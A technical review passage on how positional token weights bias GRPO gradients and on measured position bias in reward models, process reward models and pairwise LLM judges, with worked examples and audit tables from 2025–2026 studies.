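Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without biasing the gradient. Mishra and colleagues give the standard proof that, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, adding the same constant to the reward for each token doesn't change the expected gradient. A weight that depends only on the index $t$ preserves this property, because the index is fixed before the model picks the token. But some priors use relative position, $x = t/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the final length of the response. The choice of token can affect $L$, and therefore the weight on that choice.

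At a prefix with success probability $V(s)$ and baseline $b$, if every next token leads to success equally often, the expected push is

$$(V(s)-b)\sum_a \mathbb{E}[w\mid s,a]\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

With an index weight, the expectation is the same for every token $a$, so the sum is zero. With a relative weight, the sum is generally not zero. The factor $V(s)-b$ is often far from zero in GRPO, whose baseline, as Parthasarathi and colleagues note, comes from the prompt alone.

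*AVATAR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2025) uses a U-shaped weight, $1 + k(2x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the token's relative position in the solution. Suppose $k = 1$ and a solution has a 90% chance of success at index 50, against an average of 50% for the prompt. The token at index 50 determines whether the solution will be 101 or 501 tokens long, and the chance of success is the same either way. That token has a weight of 1 in the short version, where it is exactly in the middle, and 1.64 in the long version, where it is a tenth of the way through. Training therefore makes the long version more likely, though it is no better. If the chance of success were 10%, the same weights would favor the short version.

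The direction also depends on where the decision falls. A token that ends the response immediately has a weight of 2, while a token that continues it to twice the length has a weight of about 1. Kulkarni and Fazli say that dividing by length makes their method robust to responses of different lengths. The division does keep the U the same shape at every length, but it also makes the gradient depend on response length.

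Response length can skew the comparison even with flat weights. The GRPO objective in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) divides each response's sum by its number of tokens. In the example above, this division alone would favor the short version by about five to one, and adding the parabola would reduce that to about three to one.

Index weights give long responses a weaker signal per token. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the average weight is 0.25 over a response of 200 tokens and 0.05 over one of 1,000. Dividing each response's weights by their average would fix this, but the weights would then depend on the response's length again. If responses can have any length, only flat weights can be fixed in advance and have the same average for every response.

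### Shape, scale and the Adam optimizer

Since $(2x-1)^2$ averages one third between 0 and 1, the parabola $1 + k(2x-1)^2$ averages about $1 + k/3$ over a long response. At $k = 1$, the middle keeps its weight of 1, the ends get 2, and the average signal rises by a third. If such a run beats plain GRPO, the cause could be the U-shape or simply the larger signal. Dividing the weights by $1 + k/3$ removes the increase in average signal, so the U-shape can be tested on its own. At $k = 1$, the weights become 0.75 in the middle and 1.5 at the ends. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) requires its measured weights to average 1 so that they only redistribute credit.

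Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, removes part of the problem because it divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *CreditFilter* that multiplying every gradient of a run by the same constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged. This holds only if the constant applies from the start, no cap on the gradient's size takes effect, and the small number that Adam adds to the denominator is negligible. They calculate that a fourfold increase in the gradients after 100 updates would at most roughly double the size of the steps, and that the steps would be only 12% larger after another 300 updates.

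For the parabola, $1 + k/3$ is close to such a constant, so Adam should cancel most of it. But Adam can't cancel the change relative to other terms in the loss. Kulkarni and Fazli's objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the positional weight doesn't multiply that penalty. At $k = 1$ the penalty is therefore a quarter weaker relative to the average reward signal, so a comparison with plain GRPO combines the effect of the weaker penalty with the effect of the parabola's shape.

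Adam also rescales each parameter separately. If a parameter receives gradients only from tokens at one position, $w(t)$ multiplies all of them by the same constant, which cancels in Adam's update. In the table with separate parameters for every prefix, a positional weight would therefore have no effect, even on the speed of learning. Under the conditions of the lemma, the weight acts only through parameters that several positions share.

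Adam also amplifies small effects. When training makes one token less likely, all the other tokens in the vocabulary become slightly more likely, including those the model never sampled. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that these side effects cancel when the advantages in a group sum to zero. Otherwise they push every unsampled token slightly in the same direction, and Adam turns these small pushes into full-sized steps. In the paper's experiments, scaling up the negative advantages made the model's choices more random, and scaling them down made its choices more predictable.

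A positional weight can upset this balance when right and wrong solutions differ in length. For example, a right solution might have 200 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one 1,000 tokens and an advantage of −1. If we average the weighted advantage over each solution's tokens, the two averages sum to zero with flat weights, but to $0.25 - 0.05 = +0.20$ with a decay of $\gamma = 0.98$. By the reasoning of Decugis and colleagues, the model should then become more predictable simply because its wrong answers are longer.

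Two sets of weights with the same average can change a model by different amounts, because some tokens have much larger gradients than others. Zhao and colleagues trained for five steps from each of three checkpoints, once with their own weights, which average about 0.2, and once with flat weights. Their weights moved the model's output probabilities 1.4 to 2.3 times as far as the flat weights did, but moved the parameters no further.

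### When a token's features justify a weight

*CreditFilter* also contains a general theory of when to weight tokens by a feature that a program can observe. The theory starts from a token's true credit, $\delta_t$, the change in the probability of success when the model picks that token. The choice of token hardly matters at some points in a response but can decide the outcome at others, which the paper calls forks. A point's forking value is the variance of the success probability over the possible next tokens. For two equally likely tokens, it is 0.16 if they lead to success 90% and 10% of the time, and zero if both lead to success half the time.

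Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward. For a problem that the model solves half the time, they add up to 0.25, however long the solution is. They then ask which non-negative weight $w(o)$ on a feature $o$ brings $w(o)A$ closest to $\delta_t$ in mean squared error. The answer is

$$w^*(o) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_t A\mid o]}{\mathbb{E}[A^2\mid o]}\right\}.$$

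For a given prompt, if the feature is already fixed when the model picks the token, the numerator is proportional to the average forking value of tokens with that feature. If the denominator is also constant, the best weight is proportional to that average.

The index $t$ is fixed in advance, so a positional prior on $t$ is justified to the extent that its curve follows the average forking value at each position. A decaying weight suits tasks where the early tokens decide the outcome, and a U-shaped weight suits tasks where the decisions come at both ends. In the paper's counterexample, a response consists of two coin flips, and the reward depends only on the second. Both tokens are equally uncertain, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has 0.25. If the reward depended on the first flip instead, the right weights would be reversed.

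The denominator can also vary with position. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, the squared advantage is 4 for a right response and 0.25 for a wrong one. If wrong responses tend to run longer, they make up more of the responses still running at late positions. The denominator then shrinks, and the best weight rises even when the forking value is the same at every position. This rise doesn't reflect the importance of the late tokens.

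Relative position needs an extra assumption because it isn't known until the response ends. *CreditFilter* has the same problem with its feature, the rank of a token's uncertainty within its response. It assumes that once the prefix and the outcome are known, the rank and the response's length give no further information about $\delta_t$. In tests on the untrained base model, this was approximately true for the rank. The corresponding assumption for relative position fails if a token starts a detour that makes the response both longer and less likely to succeed, because the length then gives information about the choice of token.

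The forking value can't exceed $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the probability of success at that point. It is therefore near zero for tokens that state an answer the solution has already reached, which is a reason against using a U-shape for math problems. But dropping these tokens altogether can do harm. When Zhao and colleagues gave zero weight to all but the most uncertain 20% of tokens, 3–13% of responses hit the length limit without an answer, compared with at most 4% under their standard weights, which keep a small update on the closing tokens of correct solutions.

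Their training results suggest that putting the weights on the right tokens matters a great deal. With Qwen3-8B-Base, *CreditFilter* beat DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, by an average of 7.7 to 10.5 points on three math benchmarks, although it trained on about twice as many tokens and lost to DAPO on one benchmark in one of three runs. In single-run comparisons, assigning the same weights to random tokens beat DAPO by only 1–4 points, and giving the largest weights to the least uncertain tokens did 6–14 points worse than DAPO. A positional prior can put weight on the forks only to the extent that position predicts where they occur. Zhao and colleagues measured forking values by uncertainty rank, not by position, so their results don't show which positional curve, if any, would fit.

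The theory also leaves out any distortion from the architecture, since it compares only the coefficients and not the size of the gradients they multiply. To cancel a distortion $b(t)$ as well, the weight would have to be roughly proportional to $m(t)/b(t)$, where $m(t)$ is the average forking value at position $t$. Measuring $b(t)$ correctly would therefore not be enough to choose the weight, which also depends on $m(t)$.

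## Measured positional bias in reward models

A weight on response tokens can't repair a biased score, so it matters how much a reward model's scores depend on position. Reward models that compare two responses at once can favor one because of its place in the order. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order moved one model's benchmark result from 75.8 to 29.6. Other reward models score each response separately, so they can't have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models' scores depend on where the question lists the right answer.

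### Moving the right answer

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They share a training procedure but start from different language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B). The fourth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older DeBERTa-based model from 2023. The questions came from GSM8K (school math), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mix of reasoning tasks).

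Every question had four options. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt listed them as A to D, and each response named a letter and repeated that option's text. In the running-text format, the prompt listed the options in a sentence, separated by commas, and each response was only the text of one option. The reward model's choice was the response with the highest score. Fein and colleagues measured accuracy with the right answer in each slot from A to D in the first format, and with it first and then last in the sentence in the second.

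In the table, the first number in each cell is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four multiple-choice slots. The second is the difference in accuracy between listing the right answer first and last in running text. Both are in percentage points, and an unbiased model would score zero on both.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 / 37.2 | 15.0 / 19.1 | 26.7 / 12.8 | 19.8 / 24.1 |
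| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 3.3 | 14.3 / 9.5 | 6.1 / 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 2.1 | 9.2 / 4.0 | 2.4 / 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 / 18.2 | 5.3 / 3.1 | 10.8 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 / 24.3 | 0.8 / 1.8 | 5.9 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 0.0 |

The difference between the best and worst slots is larger than the standard deviation. With four slots, a standard deviation of 27.7 points implies a difference of at least 48 points, and a standard deviation of 7.6 implies at least 13.

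DeBERTa favored the last option, while the four newer models favored the first. This fits the theory that causal masks favor early tokens, because Llama and Qwen models have a causal mask and DeBERTa doesn't. But DeBERTa is also older and was trained differently, and it isn't possible to tell from one model which difference is responsible.

The mask and position encoding can't explain the size of the bias on their own. In running text, Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on GSM8K but none on BigBench. The format also matters, so no single number describes how biased Skywork-Llama-8B or Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B had the smallest spread of the five models in multiple choice but the second-largest gap in running text. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the second-largest spread in multiple choice and the smallest gap in running text.

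Part of the multiple-choice spread may come from the option letters rather than position. Each letter stays in its slot, so a preference for responses containing "A" would look the same as a preference for the first option. Running text has no letters, so its gaps are better evidence of positional bias. Guessing may also inflate the bias, because a model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has little besides position to separate the options. When DeBERTa compared a right and a wrong full solution to a GSM8K problem, its accuracy was only 49.5%, about chance.

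### Removing position from the score

Fein and colleagues correct the bias inside the reward model without retraining it. A reward model condenses the prompt and response into a vector $h$, its final-layer representation of the last token. A small output layer, the reward head, turns $h$ into a score.

For running text, the researchers collect these vectors for right answers listed first and for right answers listed last. They average each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction in which the vectors differ when only the position changes. They then remove the part of every new vector that lies along $p$,

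$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

and the reward head scores $h'$ instead of $h$. For multiple choice, they compute a direction for each slot, adjust the directions to be perpendicular to one another, and remove them all. They find the directions with 500 questions per dataset (1,172 for BigBench) and test on others. Unlike a positional weight in training, this correction can change which response scores higher.

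Suppose, as an invented example, that $h$ has two components: $q$, the strength of the model's signal that an answer is right, and $s$, which is +1 for an answer listed first and −1 for one listed last. The score is $2q + s$. If $q$ is 1 for the right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one, a right answer listed last scores 1 and a wrong answer listed first scores 1.8. Moving the right answer changes only $s$, so the correction removes $s$, and the right answer then scores 2 and the wrong one 0.8.

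Now suppose the model also registers the right answer less strongly when it comes last, so that $q$ falls from 1 to 0.3. The difference between the averages then mixes $q$ with $s$, and removing it leaves a score of about $1.47q - 0.51s$. The right answer gets 0.96 in either place, but the wrong one gets 0.07 when it comes first and 1.10 when it comes last. The correction has reversed the bias, because the model now chooses the right answer only when it comes last, where before it did so only when it came first.

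The correction worked best on DeBERTa. On GSM8K, the multiple-choice spread fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points and the running-text gap from 37.2 to 8.7. On MMLU, however, the running-text gap fell only from 19.1 to 18.2. Results for the newer models were mixed. In running text on GSM8K, the gap fell from 7.5 to 2.5 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 18.2 to 16.2 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. In multiple choice, neither Skywork-Llama-8B nor Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved significantly on any dataset.

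Across all models and datasets, the correction significantly reduced 9 of 20 multiple-choice spreads and 10 of 20 running-text gaps. It significantly increased two gaps, from 3.3 to 5.5 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU and from 2.2 to 3.3 for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. The gaps for individual datasets have no sign, so they don't show whether the preference for the first option grew or reversed.

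Fein and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the slot from $h$. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.64 and 0.94, and no more than 0.54 after one direction was removed from $h$. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the removal lowered the classifier's score from 0.89 to 0.51 but reduced the model's multiple-choice spread on GSM8K only from 17.2 to 16.0. Making position hard to predict from $h$ is therefore not enough to make accuracy independent of position.

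The researchers checked for side effects with RewardBench2, a benchmark in which reward models pick the best response to prompts about safety, reasoning and chat. The position correction changed the accuracy of the newer models by at most 0.7 percentage points, while DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.3%. The five models' results average 70.2% before the correction and 69.6% after, although the paper's summary gives 69.3% for the second figure. The paper's statistical test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more. DeBERTa also had little accuracy to lose, since its average scores for good and bad responses were almost the same (0.514 and 0.509).

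The scores changed more than the rankings. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average score gap between good and bad responses fell from 10.68 to 6.94. Fein and colleagues interpret such drops as the removal of misleading signals. But a direction learned from lists of options wouldn't affect general prompts this much unless it overlapped with something the model uses to score ordinary responses. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it would cancel a uniform reduction in the gaps between responses, but not changes in their relative sizes.

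### Process reward models and early steps

Process reward models score a solution step by step, so position here means a step's place in the response, much as it does for a weight $w(t)$. In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and reasoning in at most five steps. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution from there five times, and counted the step as good if more than half of the attempts reached the right answer. Their reward model was less accurate on the first three steps than on later ones, which they called early-step bias.

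Their correction looks ahead. The system simulates the next step, scores it, and moves the current step's score $r_t$ toward the new score:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,(r_{t+1} - r_t).$$

If a step scores 0.4, the simulated next step scores 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the step's score rises to 0.6. The simulation runs for up to three steps and stops early once the change falls below 0.05. Sun and colleagues argue that simulating further ahead and using only the final score would make the estimate too noisy.

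One experiment removed look-ahead from the full system, using two language models and four sets of questions. Answers were 0.6 to 3 percentage points more accurate with look-ahead, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, one of the eight comparisons slightly favored the system without look-ahead. Three of the sets had 500 questions and the fourth had only 125, so a single question in that set changes accuracy by 0.8 points. The direction is fairly consistent, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The comparisons also measured only final answers, so they don't show how much of the early-step bias the correction removed.

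Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to greater randomness and uncertainty in early steps. If so, the bias comes from a lack of information rather than a distortion by the architecture. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, explain that a process reward model with a causal mask scores a step without seeing what follows, and a solution with no obvious mistake so far may still go wrong later.

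The labels are also noisier when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose continuations succeed 60% of the time from an early step and 95% of the time from a late one, and a step is labeled good if most of five attempts succeed. A reward model that estimated both probabilities exactly would classify both steps as good, but the early step would receive that label only 68% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the late one. Measured accuracy would then be lower on the early step even if the reward model had no positional bias.

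*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* separates predicting whether a solution will succeed from judging whether a step is correct.

The distinction matters because a step's correctness doesn't depend on how the solution ends. This 2025 paper also found that four of the reward models it tested, including Skywork-PRM-7B, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. The paper's own models did this far less often. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) notes that Skywork-PRM and the smaller of those models both started from Qwen2.5-Math, so training explains this difference better than architecture does.

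Two benchmarks plant errors at known steps. A planted error is already wrong when it appears, so missing information plays a smaller role. In *PRMBench* (2025), process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B detected errors better the later they occurred, while general-purpose models such as GPT-4o did about equally well at every step. Uncertainty about the ending therefore can't fully explain the process reward models' improvement. But the errors differed between early and late steps, so their content may account for some of the improvement.

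The direction of the bias also varies between models. On *Socratic-PRMBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini tended to flag errors later than they occurred, whereas Math-Shepherd tended to flag steps too early, often flagging correct ones. If the architecture alone caused the bias, models with similar architectures should err in the same direction.

Unreliable early scores have a limited effect in *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO with process rewards, which gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. A wrong score for the first step affects only that step's tokens, while a wrong score for the last step affects the whole response. A positional weight that rises over the response could further reduce the effect of early errors, but it would also weaken training on early steps that the reward model scored correctly. Look-ahead is instead meant to make each step's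 score more accurate, but it requires generating extra text.

### From a biased score to a trained model

A reward model's bias toward the first option could spread to the model it trains. Suppose a question lists the right answer last, and GRPO samples four responses that each choose a different option. The reward model gives 2.3 to the wrong answer listed first, 2.0 to the right answer and 1.0 to each of the others. The advantages are about +1.24 for the first option, +0.73 for the right answer and −0.98 for the other two, so training reinforces the wrong answer more than the right one. If this happened across many questions, the model could learn to choose the first option regardless of its content.

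A weight on response tokens wouldn't prevent this, since the options are in the prompt. Fein and colleagues warn that reward models could teach positional biases in this way, but they didn't train a model on the scores. Their results also don't show whether a reward model gives more weight to the opening of a long response than to its middle. To find out, researchers would have to put the same strength or mistake at different points in a response and compare the scores. All four datasets that Fein and colleagues used have known right answers, but developers need reward models most for tasks without them, such as essays and advice.

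In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested how a different bias, the tendency to give wrong steps high scores, affects a model trained with these rewards. They trace the bias partly to training data in which most steps are correct (73.1% in PRM800K, a widely used dataset). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO twice, once with a standard process reward model and once with a corrected one. The correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% and also helped on two other math benchmarks, but accuracy fell slightly on two more. To test positional bias in a similar way, researchers could train one model on a reward model's original scores and another on its corrected scores, then reorder the options in new questions and compare how much each model's answers change.

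## Measured positional bias in pairwise judges

A pairwise judge reads both responses in one prompt, so its verdict can depend on which one comes first. A reward model that scores each response separately avoids this problem.

### The swap test and its measures

In a swap test, researchers show a judge the same two responses in both orders. The judge has followed the content if it picks the same response both times. Picking the same slot both times means choosing a different response each time, so at least one verdict is wrong, whichever response is better.

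Researchers summarize the results with three measures that are easy to confuse. The first-slot win rate minus one half shows which slot the judge favors on average. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses swap places. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the same response wins in both orders. The table gives all three measures for three invented judges, each comparing 100 pairs in both orders.

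| | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same response wins twice | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| First slot wins twice | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Second slot wins twice | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie in one order only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tie in both orders | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| First-slot win rate minus ½ | 0 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Consistency | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Judge X changes its verdict on 30 pairs when the order is swapped. It favors the first slot on half of those pairs and the second slot on the other half, so its average bias is zero. Judge Y also changes its verdict on 30 pairs, but it favors the first slot on all of them, so the first slot wins 130 of its 200 verdicts.

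If a judge never calls a tie, and $f$ and $s$ are the shares of pairs on which the first and second slots win twice, then

$$\text{first-slot win rate} - \tfrac12 = \frac{f-s}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = f+s.$$

The average bias of such a judge can therefore be zero at any flip rate, but it can't exceed half the flip rate.

Ties complicate all three measures. We get +0.08 for Judge Z by leaving out ties and assuming that the ten pairs with one tie split evenly between the slots, so the first slot wins 75 of 130 decided verdicts. If we divide by all 200 verdicts instead, the result is −0.125, and the judge seems to favor the second slot. Its flip rate is 10% if we count only pairs on which the same slot wins twice, and its consistency is 80% if we count a repeated tie as consistent.

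Consistency can also mean giving the same answer to a repeated prompt, and a judge that always picks the first slot is perfectly consistent in this sense. A judge that picks at random has no positional bias, yet it changes which response it prefers on half of all pairs when the order is swapped. Researchers also need to repeat the prompt without swapping to know how many of these changes the order caused.

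### What the 2026 audits measured

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. They measured position bias on the 2,391 comparisons of MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation. For 17 of the judges, they also measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. Position bias here is the absolute difference between the first-slot win rate and one half, so the figures don't show which slot a judge favored.

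The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, so even closely related models could differ widely. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the much older GPT-4o. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Correct, JudgeBench |
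|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |

MiniMax M2.7 is a real counterpart to Judge X. It flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but its average bias was about a tenth as large. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when the researchers repeated a prompt, so nearly all of its flips came from the answer order. A rough calculation from the audit's repeated runs suggests that two identical calls to MiniMax M2.7 would disagree on about 11% of pairs, so much of its 18.1% flip rate may be noise. Norman and colleagues warn against relying on repeat runs alone, since Qwen 3 8B was both the most repeatable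 and the most biased judge they tested.

Nine of the 17 judges, including Qwen 3 8B, have bias figures above half their flip rate, which is the maximum for a judge that always names a winner. For Qwen 3 8B, that maximum is 0.095. The figures are probably higher because MT-Bench allows ties. If the calculation counts ties in the total, as in the second figure for Judge Z, a judge's bias figure depends partly on how often it calls a tie.

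Flip rates were higher in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, where four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four models summarized each article, which gave 1,200 pairs. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first, and 57% after the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. With length controlled, they ran the swap test with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. The judges had to pick a winner, and the table shows how often each one picked the same slot in both orders.

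| Judge | Article first: first / second slot | Article last: first / second slot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

Adding the two numbers in a cell gives the flip rate, which ranges from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. Moving the article reversed the preferred slot of three judges. In seven of the eight cells, the judge favored the slot next to the article; the exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. A fixed preference for early or late text can't produce this pattern, because moving the article didn't change the order of the summaries.

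Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges. Each judge saw 50 pairs of identical responses, and Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the second slot from the share for the first. The difference was at most 0.04, or two verdicts. The same judges had a much stronger style bias. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, they preferred the markdown by margins from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Soumik averaged over both orders, so the slot can't explain this preference. Readability doesn't seem to explain it either, since two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

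The two figures come from tasks of unequal difficulty. In the test with identical texts, the judges could call a tie, which is the obvious verdict. This test shows whether a judge finds a difference that isn't there, but not how it chooses between different responses of similar quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the five judges in this test and was among the most biased in the audit by Norman and colleagues, where the responses differed. On real MT-Bench pairs, Soumik also tried recording a tie whenever a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 then had ties on 32.8% of pairs, including some it had called ties in both orders.

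### GPT-4o-mini in both directions

Two other studies seem to disagree about which slot GPT-4o-mini favors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had it compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, and reports that the first response won the majority on 21 questions (72%). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had it judge 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, using SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27, so it favored the second slot on 91% of these pairs.

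The 72% is a share of all questions, while the 91% is a share of only the 300 pairs where the judge picked the same slot both times. It picked the second slot both times on 27% of all 1,000 pairs.

The 21 of 29 may not measure position bias. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, wrote every response A, and GPT-4o wrote every response B. Yagubyan describes their order as random in each trial. If "A" in the results meant the first slot, a judge that chose by content would have split its 50 verdicts on each question about evenly, because the better answer would have been in each slot about half the time. But on at least half of the questions, 48 or more of the 50 verdicts had the same label. GPT-4o-mini would have had to choose by slot almost regardless of content on those questions, yet Norman and colleagues found that it flipped on only 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs. More likely, "A" meant GPT-4o-mini's response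 in either slot, and the result shows a preference for its own answers. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the effect. If the order was in fact fixed, the data can't separate self-preference from position bias.

The task is another possible explanation, since one study used general questions and the other used summaries. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second slot on the *Guardian* summaries when it had to pick a winner, whether the article came first or last. But the wording of the prompt can reverse the bias on the same task. With the article last, the judge picked the first slot in 37.2% of verdicts when it had to pick a winner. Adding the option to call the summaries equal raised the first slot's share to 59.5%, although the judge used that option in only 0.5% of verdicts. Repeating an identical prompt changed only about 2% of its verdicts, so the reversal is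 too large to be noise.

The prompt's layout doesn't consistently predict which slot judges favor either. Zhang and colleagues placed the source text before the summaries, next to the first slot. All three of their judges leaned toward the second slot, whereas most judges leaned toward the first with the *Guardian* articles in that layout.

Answer format may matter too. Zhang and colleagues asked for only a single letter. Claude Haiku 4.5, another of their judges, picked the second slot both times on 794 of the 1,000 pairs and the first slot both times on one. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, which recorded the judges' written reasoning along with their verdicts, the same model flipped on 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs. The two studies also differ in task and in how close the responses were, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the single-letter format caused the bias. Running the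 same pairs through both prompts would show whether it did.

### Why close pairs flip more

Zhang and colleagues use a simple model in which a judge weighs content against position. Let $\theta$ be the strength of its preference for response 1 over response 2, and $\beta$ the pull of the first slot. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks response 1 are

$$2\theta + 2\beta \ \text{ when response 1 comes first}, \qquad 2\theta - 2\beta \ \text{ when it comes second}.$$

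Swapping the order changes the more likely winner when $|\beta| > |\theta|$. A judge with a moderate slot preference can therefore be consistent on clear-cut pairs but unreliable on close ones.

Their estimates of $\beta$ on SummEval are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative value means the judge favors the second slot. Under the model, these judges would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time.

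The flip rates partly fit this account. Across the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both benchmarks, the average flip rate rose from about 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Four judges flipped less on JudgeBench, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were right on more than 95% of its pairs. The flip rate apparently depends on how hard a pair is for the particular judge. But some of this link is built in, because a flip on a pair with one correct response means the judge was wrong at least once.

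*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues for the finding that position bias grows as the quality gap shrinks. In its own data on the *Guardian* summaries, similarity barely differed between the pairs that judges flipped on and those they ranked consistently (0.876 against 0.868 on a measure based on text embeddings). But textual similarity is a poor measure of the quality gap, because one wrong number can make a summary worse than a nearly identical one, and two very different summaries can be equally good.

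The researchers had the judges write an analysis of each summary, then compare the summaries on four criteria, with ties allowed. The median share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order was 43% for informativeness but 4% for fluency. All the summaries were fluent enough that most judges called ties on fluency in both orders. Informativeness required them to decide which facts mattered more, which they did less reliably. Position seems to influence a judge most when it sees a difference but can't tell which response is better. This would also explain why the identical responses in Soumik's test produced almost no bias, even though their quality gap was zero.

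### From the model's output to a verdict

Allowing ties, on its own, often made the *Guardian* judges less stable. When they gave an overall preference, adding an "equal" option raised the share of pairs with any change of verdict between the two orders in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, that share rose from 27% to 39%. The model picked the same slot twice less often, but on 26% of pairs it called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%.

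Allowing ties and having judges write an analysis of each summary worked better. This cut order disagreement by 44–65% in all eight settings, compared with judging the same criteria without either change. But the judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. Some of the improvement therefore came from judges declining to choose. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether those ties were correct.

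More reasoning can also make verdicts steadier, with fewer ties. Soumik had judges score five criteria and reason step by step before giving a verdict, again recording a tie when the two orders produced different verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, ties fell from 32.8% with the basic prompt to 12.5%, and agreement with human labels rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

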